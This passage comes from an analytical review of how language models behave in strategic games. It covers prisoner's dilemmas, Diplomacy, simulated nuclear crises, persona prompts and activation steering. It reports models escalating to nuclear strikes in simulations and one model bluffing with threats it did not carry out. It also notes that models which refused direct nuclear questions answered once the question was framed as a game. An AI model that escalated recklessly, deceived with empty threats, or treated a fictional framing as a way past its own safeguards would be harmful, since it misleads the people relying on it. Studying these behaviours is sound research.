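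Although this stubbornness resembles holding a position in a board game, a cautious player who foresaw the other's choice would have matched it. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternating pattern from the fifth round on. When the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns. The problem was that GPT-4 did not use what it could predict, and the researchers could not have learned this from its moves alone.

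GPT-4 is an old model, and later models differ from one another in how they play. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarises an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when this led to heavy losses against hostile opponents. Their play was agreeable but risky, since a player who cooperates with a likely defector may get the worst payoff in the game.

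Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They report that the models differed markedly in how they forgave and exploited their partners, and that some responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. Using five to ten sample scenarios, they could predict about half the variation in a model's choices in new scenarios.

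The same study found that a model cooperates with a stranger as much as with a copy of itself if it expects the stranger's choices to match its own. Suppose a player believes that the other will make the same choice with probability q, and treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. With the payoffs used by Akata and colleagues, cooperating is then worth 8q and defecting 5q + 10(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 77 per cent. Copies of one model may therefore avoid conflict because they expect each other to choose alike, rather than out of caution. Chan's seven copies of Claude could have reasoned this way only if they knew or guessed who the other players were.

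### Fairness, agreeableness and fear of refusal

Two simple games can help separate the reasons for making concessions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. The dictator game is the same except that the other player cannot refuse.

Suppose a selfish player proposes how to split $10, and is sure that the other player will accept $5 but less sure about $2. A risk-neutral player does better by offering $2 if the chance that it is accepted is above 62.5 per cent. With the square-root utility used earlier, that chance must be above 79 per cent. Between those two figures, the risk-averse player offers $5 and the risk-neutral one offers $2, although neither cares about fairness. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, both would keep everything, so risk aversion cannot explain why a model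 gives money away there.

Agreeableness needs another test, which could be a dictator game where the recipient can ask for a larger share but cannot punish a refusal. A model that gives more when asked is yielding to the request itself. When Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople on request in Diplomacy, it might have been agreeable in this sense, or it might have been trying to avoid an attack.

These motives are hard to tell apart in longer negotiations. John Nash's standard theory of bargaining predicts the split that maximises the product of the two players' gains in utility. If a risk-averse player with square-root utility bargains over $10 with a risk-neutral player, the risk-averse player's predicted share x maximises √x · (10 − x), which gives x = $3.33. A model that was generous or easily persuaded could end up with the same poor deal.

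Akata and colleagues cite early studies of both games, including one with GPT-3 as the dictator, in which changing the prompt made models more or less self-interested. A model's offer under a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of its default behaviour, and an even split alone does not reveal its attitude to risk.

### Early crisis simulations

Researchers who study simulated crises have mostly worried about models being too aggressive. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that most of the models they tested escalated, even when the scenario began without a conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such simulation, in which eight countries run by language models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war, during a 14-day crisis.

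Rivera and colleagues also observed arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. An arms race is ambiguous evidence, because a defensive player also builds up forces. The sudden attacks are harder to reconcile with defensive play.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 21 teams, and each model simulated whole teams. The teams first set rules for using a new automated weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

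GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. "About as often" is a loose standard, because with only 21 human teams the comparison could easily have missed moderate differences on these actions. The clearest differences did not show the models to be consistently more or less cautious than the experts. The models were more likely to order the crew to hold fire unless fired upon, but they also gave the automated weapon a larger role, with GPT-3.5 favouring fully automatic fire and GPT-4 automatic targeting.

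The two models also differed from each other, with GPT-3.5 firing at Chinese vessels more often and GPT-4 more often choosing to maintain a defensive position. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They are also weak evidence about default behaviour, because the researchers asked each model to imitate a team of people with given backgrounds.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

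The models chose from a list of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only a description of each action, but the software also gave each one a number. A return to the starting positions counted as 0, a full-scale conventional assault as 80, a nuclear warning as 125, a limited nuclear strike as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1000. Eight kinds of concession had negative numbers. The side that chose the action with the higher number generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

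Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table's win and loss counts leave out games between copies of the same model. The average level is the mean of the numbers assigned to the actions a model chose.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Average level, no deadline | Average level, deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
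|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 | 79% |

At least one side used a nuclear weapon in all but one of the 21 games, GPT-5.2's game against itself. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Claude repeatedly threatened to destroy cities but never went further.

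No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. When models backed down, they reduced the violence without offering the other side anything.

Nuclear threats rarely made a rival back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level actions, which include warnings, and after 14 or 18 per cent of actual uses of nuclear weapons, depending on which of the paper's two counts is used. Payne's summary for King's College London, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25 per cent as the figure for battlefield use, which makes the weapons look somewhat more effective than the paper does.

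### The passive model and the deadline

GPT-5.2's games without a deadline are the best evidence of default caution in these crises. GPT-5.2 held back and lost, even though it was told in its briefings that backing down would look weak and the rules rewarded escalation. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline (counting both sides of the game against itself) and in all eight with a deadline.

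Even so, GPT-5.2 was passive only compared with its rivals. Its average action was close to a full-scale conventional assault, although a few nuclear warnings can raise such an average considerably. It also made 241 threats, compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to carry them out. Claude, one of its opponents, described it as a systematic bluffer and kept escalating.

Payne asked the models for a forecast before each move, which makes it possible to compare what they expected with what they did. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points, while Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by 55 and Claude's forecasts were nearly unbiased. Like GPT-4 when it disbanded its armies in Welfare Diplomacy, GPT-5.2 expected more restraint from other players than they showed, so pessimism about its opponents does not explain why it held back.

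But optimism can't fully explain GPT-5.2's restraint. A player who expects a restrained rival can gain ground by escalating slightly more than the rival does, and GPT-5.2 sometimes described how its rivals were exploiting its restraint but kept playing the same way. It wrote that it wanted to regain territory while avoiding nuclear war. A player with that goal may be willing to lose a game to avoid escalation, which is different from playing safe in order to win.

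Payne suggests that training with human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, and that only strong pressure overcomes this reluctance. He acknowledges that an outsider cannot prove it. Claude and Gemini, whose developers also train them to be helpful and harmless, escalated without a deadline, so the explanation applies at most to how OpenAI trained this particular model.

The change in GPT-5.2's play under a deadline may not require a change in its attitude to risk. A player who is behind on the last turn will lose by waiting, so even a small chance of success can justify a gamble. On the final turn of a contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

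The games without a deadline also had a last turn, and the models knew when it would come. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond a nuclear warning. Knowing when the game would end was not enough to make the losing side gamble. The briefings for the deadline games added other pressures. In one, whoever held more territory at the end would get all the minerals, and in two others, defeat would destroy the state or its government.

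Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, since each scenario was played only with a deadline or only without one. He mentions earlier rounds of a first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated when the software did not enforce the deadline. Those rounds would be a better comparison, but he gives no results for them, and the scenario is not on his list of games without a deadline. Playing every scenario both with and without a deadline could separate the two effects.

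The number of games is also small. GPT-5.2 won none of four games without a deadline and six of eight with one, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 16. Three of the four games without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest opponent, while five of the eight with a deadline were against Gemini. The evidence that GPT-5.2 played differently is stronger than the evidence that it won more, because the median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900.

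### Does the scenario invite escalation?

One objection to these findings is that the scenarios push models to escalate. This objection is fairly strong for Payne's results. His first-strike briefing told the players that success required decisive nuclear action, and another briefing warned that appearing weak would cause allies to defect. One of the two leaders the models played was also described as having a high tolerance for risk.

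The scoring also favored escalation. A player that conceded lost territory unless its rival conceded even more, and the only material benefit was smaller losses in the fighting. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one first to make their threats count. The models did not see these numbers, but they could see territory change hands after each turn. Their refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence of a warlike default, and peaceful play in Welfare Diplomacy is weak evidence of a peaceful one for the same reason.

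Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used no scoring in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models single decisions in 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models could do nothing further, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. They did not see what happened next and had no territory to win.

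They were far less willing to use nuclear weapons than the models in Payne's games. The share of answers that threatened or used them ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Z.ai's GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also avoided any escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

The two studies are not directly comparable, because a 20-turn game gives each player many chances to use a weapon and an opponent who may use one first. Still, one would expect this gap if much of the escalation came from the contest and its rules.

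Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by adding sentences saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. This supports the suspicion that Payne's deadline briefings partly explain the results of that study, although many models did not respond to such language in the same way.

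The models gave the same answer in all five runs of a prompt in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases, with the options in a new order each time. A model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would do so in about 44 per cent of cases, so the answers were less erratic than the low figure suggests. The variation is still a problem for Payne's study, in which each pair of rival models played only six games, spread over several scenarios. In a long game, one unusual choice can provoke a response and change the rest of the game.

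The objection about wording also applies to board games, where a prompt can encourage either defense or expansion. Chan asked Han's player first about threats to its survival, while Duffy and colleagues told their players to expand. If Payne's briefings prevent us from concluding that Claude Sonnet 4 is naturally hawkish, Han's prompt should also prevent us from concluding that Claude Opus 4.6 is naturally defensive.

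### Actions without victims

Another objection is that nobody dies in a simulation, so a model has no reason to treat a nuclear strike as more than a strong move. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found some support for this. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game between two invented countries.

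Some models thus answer or refuse depending on whether the setting is fictional, and their moves in a game are a poor guide to what they would recommend in a real crisis. A refusal doesn't measure risk aversion either, since a model may refuse because its training discourages the subject.

The lack of real victims cannot by itself explain why models seem warlike in simulated crises but timid in Diplomacy, because Diplomacy has no real victims either. Many of the models that Duffy and colleagues tested in Diplomacy still ordered their units to hold more than half the time. The fictional setting does limit what either kind of game can show about real decisions.

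The number of players may be a better explanation. Payne's crises had only two sides, and whatever territory one lost, the other gained. In a truel or Risk, a player who holds back can leave the others to fight each other. With only two players, nobody else can weaken the rival, so restraint loses one of its main advantages. The same good player could therefore hold back in Diplomacy and escalate in Payne's game.

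The eight-country simulations do not have this limitation, and most of the models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated in them. But those models date from 2023 or earlier, and a country in a simulated crisis may gain nothing by waiting for two others to exhaust each other. An experimenter could add a third nuclear power to Payne's game and let it take territory from whichever side was weaker. If GPT-5.2 still held back but won more often, that would suggest its restraint is less a fault in the model than a strategy that suits some games better than others.

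## Persona prompts and instructions

Payne's deadline briefings and the questions in Han's prompt suggest that a few sentences can change how a model plays. Other researchers have tested this more directly by changing the character, role or instructions given to a model before it plays. These prompts work in different ways, and a prompt may change how a model talks without changing how it plays.

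### A name, a trait or a policy

An experimenter who wants a language model to play more boldly in a game like Risk could prompt it with "You are a retired general", "You take risks" or "Attack whenever you have twice as many armies as the defender".

A prompt that names a character, such as a retired general, leaves the most for the model to infer. The model has to work out what the character is like, what that implies in this game, and which legal move fits. One model may associate generals with boldness and another with patience. A model may also write like a general without changing its moves.

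Stating a trait removes the first of these steps, but "You take risks" doesn't specify which risks to take. Attacking a stronger neighbour and leaving a border empty are both risks. In Welfare Diplomacy, GPT-4 disbanded Austria's last unit and described that as a risk too.

A policy such as "Attack whenever you have twice as many armies" is the most likely to change a model's moves because it specifies both the situation and the action. It can still fail if the model miscounts the armies, the situation never arises, or another part of the prompt conflicts with it. If the model does attack, it has followed an instruction, which is little evidence of how it plays by default and no evidence that attacking was wise.

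Prompts often mix personas with instructions. Duffy and colleagues' most aggressive Diplomacy prompt required captures and called the units conquistadors, so either could have caused the fall in hold orders.

### Fifty characters in a game like Risk

Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, tested personas whose descriptions included nothing about how to play. Their game, PERIL, resembles Risk. On each turn, players place new armies, attack neighbouring regions and move armies between their own regions. A player wins by conquering the whole map.

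Before the game, a language model set weights for a list of simple rules, such as attacking when it had at least twice as many units as the defender, or placing units next to the player with the most regions. A program then chose every move during the game. It scored the legal moves according to these weights and picked one at random, favouring those with high scores. A move with a score of 50 was ten times as likely to be picked as a move with a score of 5.

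To find characters, the researchers took 175,000 short descriptions from Persona Hub, a collection of a billion computer-generated personas. GPT-4o-mini rated each one on five features, including strategic thinking, military experience and willingness to take risks. A search program then selected 50 descriptions that differed widely on all five. They included a retired CIA officer, a struggling high school student and a rare bird species.

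Four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small) turned these characters into weights in two ways. In the direct method, the model read a character's description and the rules, then gave each rule a weight from 0 to 100, with 5 as the default.

In the other method, the model filled in a personality questionnaire in character, rating how true statements were, such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." A scoring key hidden from the model converted the answers into points for or against particular rules. Agreeing with the statement about peripheral regions counted for placing units away from enemies and against placing them next to the leading player. A rule with half of its possible points got a weight of about 29, while a rule with a score of zero kept the default of 5. GPT-4 drafted the questionnaire and the researchers edited it,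 so the scoring key partly determined the weights, which the direct method left to the model.

The 50 characters then played tournaments of 1,225 two-player games, scored with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. When GPT-4o used the questionnaire, characters rated as better strategic thinkers tended to finish higher, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.40 in two tournaments. With direct weights, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.05. Licato and colleagues conclude that asking a model to act in character may not produce realistic and varied decisions without something like the questionnaire.

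Personas can also affect play reliably without such a step. The final rankings were more repeatable with the direct method, whose two tournaments had a correlation of 0.52, against 0.28 for the questionnaire. The direct weights therefore made a consistent difference to who won, but that difference had little to do with how strategic a character sounded. With the questionnaire, the consistent differences were smaller but mostly matched the descriptions. Rankings that repeat at only 0.28 can hardly correlate with anything above about 0.53 (the square root of 0.28), and the correlations with strategic thinking came close to that limit.

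A repeatable ranking doesn't prove that the character caused it, either. GPT-4o produced only one set of weights for each method, and a model may give the same character quite different weights when asked again. The other models produced two sets, and Llama 3's sometimes led to very different rankings. With the direct method, a newly promoted major general finished in the top five in one tournament with the first set of weights, but in the bottom three in both tournaments with the second. Other characters were more consistent, such as a US Army veteran who finished in the bottom five in three of the four tournaments.

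The advantage of the questionnaire also varied between models. For Llama 3, most correlations between the character ratings and the results were not significant even with the questionnaire, while Llama 4 had some significant correlations, of up to 0.38, without it.

Using a two-player game may have hidden some effects. GPT-4o's direct weights varied with the character, and some correlated with the ratings at above 0.5. But many of the rules concern which opponent to confront, such as the one with the most or fewest regions, which makes little difference when there is only one. A character could therefore change the settings without changing the results. The same settings might matter more in a six-player game.

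The closest measure of defensiveness in Licato and colleagues' study is the weight for passing in the attack phase, where 100 means never attacking and 0 means always attacking. They did not count how often players stayed on the defensive. With the questionnaire, the passing weight barely correlated with the character's willingness to take risks. Across seven sets of weights, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.18, and none was statistically significant. Characters rated as strategic thinkers were more inclined to attack. Their passing weights were lower in all seven sets, significantly so in six.

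Because each player's weights stayed the same for the whole game, no opponent could adapt to a cautious or aggressive rival.

### Twenty characters in Split or Steal

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), the models chose their own moves, and the prompts explicitly stated the characters' traits. In each of the 15 rounds of Split or Steal, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players exchange messages and then secretly choose whether to split or steal. Each earns 3 points if both split and 1 if both steal. If only one steals, that player earns 5 and the other gets nothing.

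Four small open models (Mistral's Ministral 3 3B, Microsoft's phi4 14B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 e4b) each played 20 characters. One was Pedro, a car salesman who always thinks of his own financial gain, and another was Beatriz, a psychology student who believes the best of people. The partner was always OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Its prompt included instructions on how to talk but no strategy.

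Each model played each character at two temperature settings, for a total of 160 sessions, all in European Portuguese. Language affected cooperation in the multilingual experiments described earlier, so the results may not hold in English.

Both players split in about 74 per cent of rounds, so the models with personas stole in at most 26 per cent. At both temperatures, phi4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, so many very different personas must have made the same moves. The two Gemma models varied more. At the lower temperature, for example, Gemma 3 sometimes split until its partner stole and then stole for the rest of the game.

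Leon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the characters into five groups by personality. The trusting and dutiful groups cooperated most consistently. The "analytical" group stole most often from a partner who split, but it contained only two characters, a detached rationalist and a gambler. The researchers did not test a model without a persona, so it is unclear whether the selfish characters made the models steal more than usual or the kind ones made them steal less.

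This study did not measure defensiveness either, but two of its characters have clear attitudes to risk. André, the gambler, prefers a big win to playing safe, while Carla, a nurse and mother of two, always takes a guaranteed gain rather than risk everything. In a single round, stealing is the safe choice because it always earns at least 1 point, while splitting may earn nothing. Yet André belongs to the group that exploited its partner most, and Carla to one of the most cooperative groups.

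If these two personas played like the rest of their groups, their moves did not follow simply from their attitudes to risk. The models may have associated gambling with ruthlessness and motherhood with kindness, or they may have accounted for the risk that stealing now leads to retaliation later.

The partner could adapt, because it remembered every earlier message and choice. A model's rate of stealing therefore reflects how its partner treated it as well as its persona. The groups that exploited the partner most were also slightly more likely to be exploited by it, as one would expect if the partner sometimes retaliated. Ministral often revealed its decision at the end of its message, which may also have influenced the partner's choice. Leon and colleagues recommend giving the partner a fixed strategy in future, which would make it easier to tell how much of a player's behaviour comes from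 its persona.

What the players said was somewhat related to their moves. Messages about friendship were more common when a player split, and the partner talked more about money and vengeance when it stole. But the players spoke before they chose, so the talk may have influenced the choice, or both may have followed from the same plan. Emotional tone was a poor predictor of the moves, because the messages were mostly neutral or happy whatever happened.

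### Roles and payoffs in a climate game

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) compared the effect of roles with the effect of instructions to follow the payoffs. In its four-player game, the industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, the government regulates or doesn't, the activist campaigns or stays quiet, and the citizen buys green products or cheap ones. Each player chooses once, and all four choose at the same time.

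The researchers wrote 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, everyone making the green choice is a Nash equilibrium. In the other 12, it is not, but everyone making the opposite choice is. In one of those 12, a debt crisis, the industrialist earns at least 9.5 by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, whatever the others do.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad had the same model play all four parts, with either a description of each role or a neutral prompt. The model either saw the payoffs of all 16 possible outcomes or had to infer them from the story. They ran every scenario five times under each of these four conditions. The table shows how often the four choices formed an equilibrium. The last column covers the 12 scenarios that favour polluting, and the other columns cover the 41 green scenarios.

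| Model | Role, payoffs hidden | Role, payoffs visible | Neutral, payoffs hidden | Neutral, payoffs visible | Polluting scenarios: neutral, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 89% | 75% | 96% | 17% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 98% | 96% | 53% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99.5% | 98% | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 90% | 98% | 50% | 0% |

In the polluting scenarios, Qwen 7B was the only model that reached an equilibrium under any of the other three conditions. It did so in 7 per cent of runs when the payoffs were hidden, with or without a role. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress behaviour that follows the payoffs.

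However, the neutral prompt also added instructions when it removed the role. Each agent was told to choose a best response to what it expected the others to do, with the Nash equilibrium as the goal. The prompt also described both actions in the same words. The researchers gave agents that could see the payoffs a further instruction to look for an equilibrium. Qwen's high scores in the last column therefore show what it can do when given a policy and the payoffs, but not how it plays without a role or a policy.

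With the neutral prompt and visible payoffs, Qwen 32B was not simply following the payoffs either. If it had been, it should also have reached an equilibrium in the green scenarios, but it did so only 17 per cent of the time. It chose all green in just 10 of 265 runs, although that was an equilibrium in 205 of them. This combination of prompt and visible payoffs may have made it less likely to choose green actions, even where they gave a higher payoff.

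It is also unclear which equilibrium Qwen reached in the polluting scenarios. Manoranjan and Gaikwad count these results as cases where every agent chose to pollute. But their detailed record lists no such outcome in any condition, even though Qwen 32B reached an equilibrium in 54 of its 60 runs. Either the record is wrong or the agents reached a different equilibrium.

The equilibrium rate can also hide changes in individual moves, because a single agent's wrong choice prevents an equilibrium. If each of the four agents made the right choice 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would reach the equilibrium in 41 per cent of runs. An activist who always campaigned could keep the rate at zero even if the other three always made the right choice.

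The counts of all-green outcomes suggest that something like this happened. In the polluting scenarios with roles, all four agents made the green choice in 98 of 240 runs across the four models when payoffs were hidden, and in none when they could see the payoffs. In the green scenarios, agents with the same roles and visible payoffs still reached an equilibrium in 75 to 99.5 per cent of runs. If the counts are right, agents with roles responded to the payoffs, but in the polluting scenarios this did not bring all four to the equilibrium.

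The roles did affect moves when the payoffs were hidden. With the neutral prompt, the all-green outcome occurred in 49 of 240 runs in the polluting scenarios, half as often as with roles. This is not surprising, because the role descriptions include reasons for acting as well as a name. The industrialist is told that scandals could bring harsh regulation, and the citizen is told that green products lead to cleaner communities.

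Manoranjan and Gaikwad also wrote versions of the prompt that come close to separating a name, a trait and a policy. In one, they gave only the role's name. In another, they gave each role an extreme attitude, such as an industrialist's view of regulation as a threat. In a third, they kept the original description but told the agent to maximise its payoff and use the persona only for style.

Across the versions, each scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 kinds of outcome, depending on the model. The researchers do not report which version led to which outcome, and some of the variety could be chance, since the same prompt can produce different choices when it is run again. Results for each version would be the most useful addition to this study, because they could show whether the instruction to maximise the payoff overrode the role.

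None of the four choices is clearly defensive, so the study does not directly test turtling. It also does not test adaptation, because each game lasts only one round. There was no later round in which an industrialist who polluted might face a boycott, or a government that held back might see whether others took advantage.

### When the same instruction has opposite effects

When Za and colleagues told models to be rational, some model families responded in opposite ways. This may be because even an instruction that sounds like a policy can fail to specify which option to choose. The researchers suggest that such instructions could be used to steer a model's behaviour, but anyone who tried this would first have to find out how the instruction changes each model's choices.

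In Split or Steal, models could interpret an instruction to be "rational" differently. One might steal, because stealing earns more in any single round. Another might split, because it expects an equally rational partner to do the same. The instruction "Steal in every round" would avoid this ambiguity.

The opposite responses also make average results misleading. If the instruction made one model steal 20 percentage points more often and another 20 points less often, the average change would be zero, although both models had changed their play considerably. The same could happen with an instruction to be bold or careful, so researchers have to report its effect on each model separately.

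Even a model that understood "rational" perfectly would not become consistently bolder or more cautious. In Carter's truel, it would hold its fire if it were the weakest player and shoot at Blue if it were the second-best shot, so the number of shots it fired would depend mostly on which player it was.

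## Activation steering

A prompt affects a model's moves only through the model's interpretation of the words, which is how one instruction to be rational could push two models in opposite directions. Activation steering changes the model's activations directly. This requires access to the activations, so experimenters outside the companies that make the models can steer only open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models in this research have between 2 and 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best Diplomacy players.

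### Building and using a steering vector

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has an activation, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Steering relies on the finding that some traits correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model's output show more of the trait.

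To find a direction for altruism, an experimenter collects pairs of responses to the same questions, one altruistic and one selfish. The experimenter then runs the model on each response, records the activations at a chosen layer and averages them over the tokens. If Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the averages for the altruistic and selfish responses in pair i, the steering vector x is the mean difference over all n pairs:

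x = (1/n) · Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

Averaging over many pairs removes much of what is peculiar to any one question. While the model plays, software replaces the activation a at that layer with

a + βx

A positive β pushes the model towards the trait, a negative β pushes it away, and a β of zero leaves it alone.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. On the first question, the altruistic response averages (3, 1) and the selfish one (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). On the second, the averages are (4, 3) and (2, 0), a difference of (2, 3). The mean difference is x = (2, 1). If the activation during a game is (1, 4), then β = 1 changes it to (3, 5), β = −1 to (−1, 3) and β = 3 to (7, 7). None of the four averages contains a number above 4, so (7, 7) may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, which is one reason strong steering can produce nonsense.

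The vector can also measure a trait without changing it. The measurement is the projection of a onto x, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers of a and x and adding the results. For a = (1, 4) and x = (2, 1), the projection is 1 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 6, and steering with β = 3 raises it to 21.

### Altruism in six games

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) applied this method to Qwen 2.5-7B, a small 28-layer model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers. Sun and Zhang put each dilemma to the model with five prompts that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated the responses from 0 to 100, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50. They steered at layer 20, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret.

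The model then made single decisions in six games, including the dictator game, the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, it chose how much of $100 to send to a partner, who would receive three times that amount and decide how much to return. In an overfishing game, two players took fish from a lake whose stock collapsed if they took more than 100 in total. In an apology game, the model had cost the other player $100 and chose how much to pay in compensation.

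In the dictator game, the model gave away an average of $15 without steering and $55 with β = 3. Positive steering also raised its offers in the ultimatum and apology games and made it cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma. Its reasons in the dictator game changed too. At β = 3, the word "kind" went from almost never appearing to appearing about once per response, and "utility" nearly disappeared.

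Steering away from altruism had much weaker effects. The model became slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but beyond that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the model. In support of this, the prompts that encouraged self-interest produced much the same ratings and projections as no prompt.

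There are simpler explanations. A model that gives $15 can cut its gift by at most $15 but can raise it by $85, so negative steering has less room to lower the gift than positive steering has to raise it. Strongly negative steering could have raised the gift by confusing the model, since a model that picked a number between 0 and 100 at random would give $50 on average. At large values of β in either direction, the model's answers became less varied, its reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

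The $55 gift is also close to what random choice would produce, but confusion is a less likely explanation here because the model gave kinder reasons as its gifts rose. Sun and Zhang don't report steering with a random vector of the same length, which would be a good check. If that also raised the gifts to around $50, much of the effect would have nothing to do with altruism.

### Sounding forgiving and playing safe

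Sun and Zhang built a vector for forgiveness in the same way and tested it in eight situations, most involving a partner who had betrayed or cheated someone. When β was positive, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's responses as more forgiving in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in several of them.

In the trust game, for example, the model at high β wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30, which it presented as a measured sign of trust that avoided unnecessary risk. The unsteered model more often sympathised with the partner's difficulties, stressed the possible gains and sent more. Sending $30 guarantees the model $70, and leaves it with $115 if the partner returns half of the $90 it receives. Sending all $100 leaves the model with $150 if the partner returns half, and nothing if the partner keeps everything.

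The forgiveness vector thus made the model play more cautiously, although nobody had asked for caution. The paired responses may explain why, since the forgiving prompts mentioned restoring and rebuilding trust, and a small first payment is a natural way to do that. A small payment is also a sensible response to a partner who returned nothing last time, so the lower payments don't show that the model had become too cautious.

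However, caution can't explain all of the results. In one game, the model could pay $5 to deduct $15 from a partner who had taken too much. Punishment cost the model money and protected nothing, yet its choices here also became less forgiving as β increased.

A researcher who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the steering worked in all of these games. The altruism vector also changed ratings more than behavior. In the apology game, the altruism rating tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, but the payment rose by only half. Counting a model's attacks is therefore a better test of whether steering made it play more boldly than asking another model whether its plans sound bold.

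Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expected of others. They reversed the games so that the model predicted how much the other player would give it or whether that player would forgive it. Steering with the expectation vectors changed these predictions more than steering with the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness. The model's own conduct and its expectations of others therefore seem to correspond to partly separate directions in its activations.

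That separation could help show whether frequent holding in Diplomacy comes from pessimism about the neighbours or from risk aversion. An experimenter could steer only the model's expectations of its neighbours. If the model then advanced more often, pessimism would be the more likely cause of its earlier holds. This would work only if the expectation vector left the model's own attitudes mostly unchanged. Sun and Zhang did not establish this, because they compared the vectors by their effects on predictions rather than on the model's own moves.

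### A feature for good faith

*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) took steering directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of from paired responses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

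Each model read a record of three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and chose between "project green" (cooperating) and "project blue" (defecting). Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4³ = 64 possible records. Chojnacki averaged the probability of defection over all 64.

In Llama 3 8B, one feature was active on phrases such as "good faith" and "bad faith". The model defected about 70 per cent of the time without steering, 47 per cent with the feature added and 75 per cent with it subtracted. Adding the feature therefore lowered defection by about 23 points. The paper's abstract reports a 28-point reduction, which is the gap between the two steered conditions. A table in the appendix reverses the two steered figures, which would mean that adding the feature increased defection. Anyone who wanted to use the feature would first have to check whether adding or subtracting it makes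 the model cooperate.

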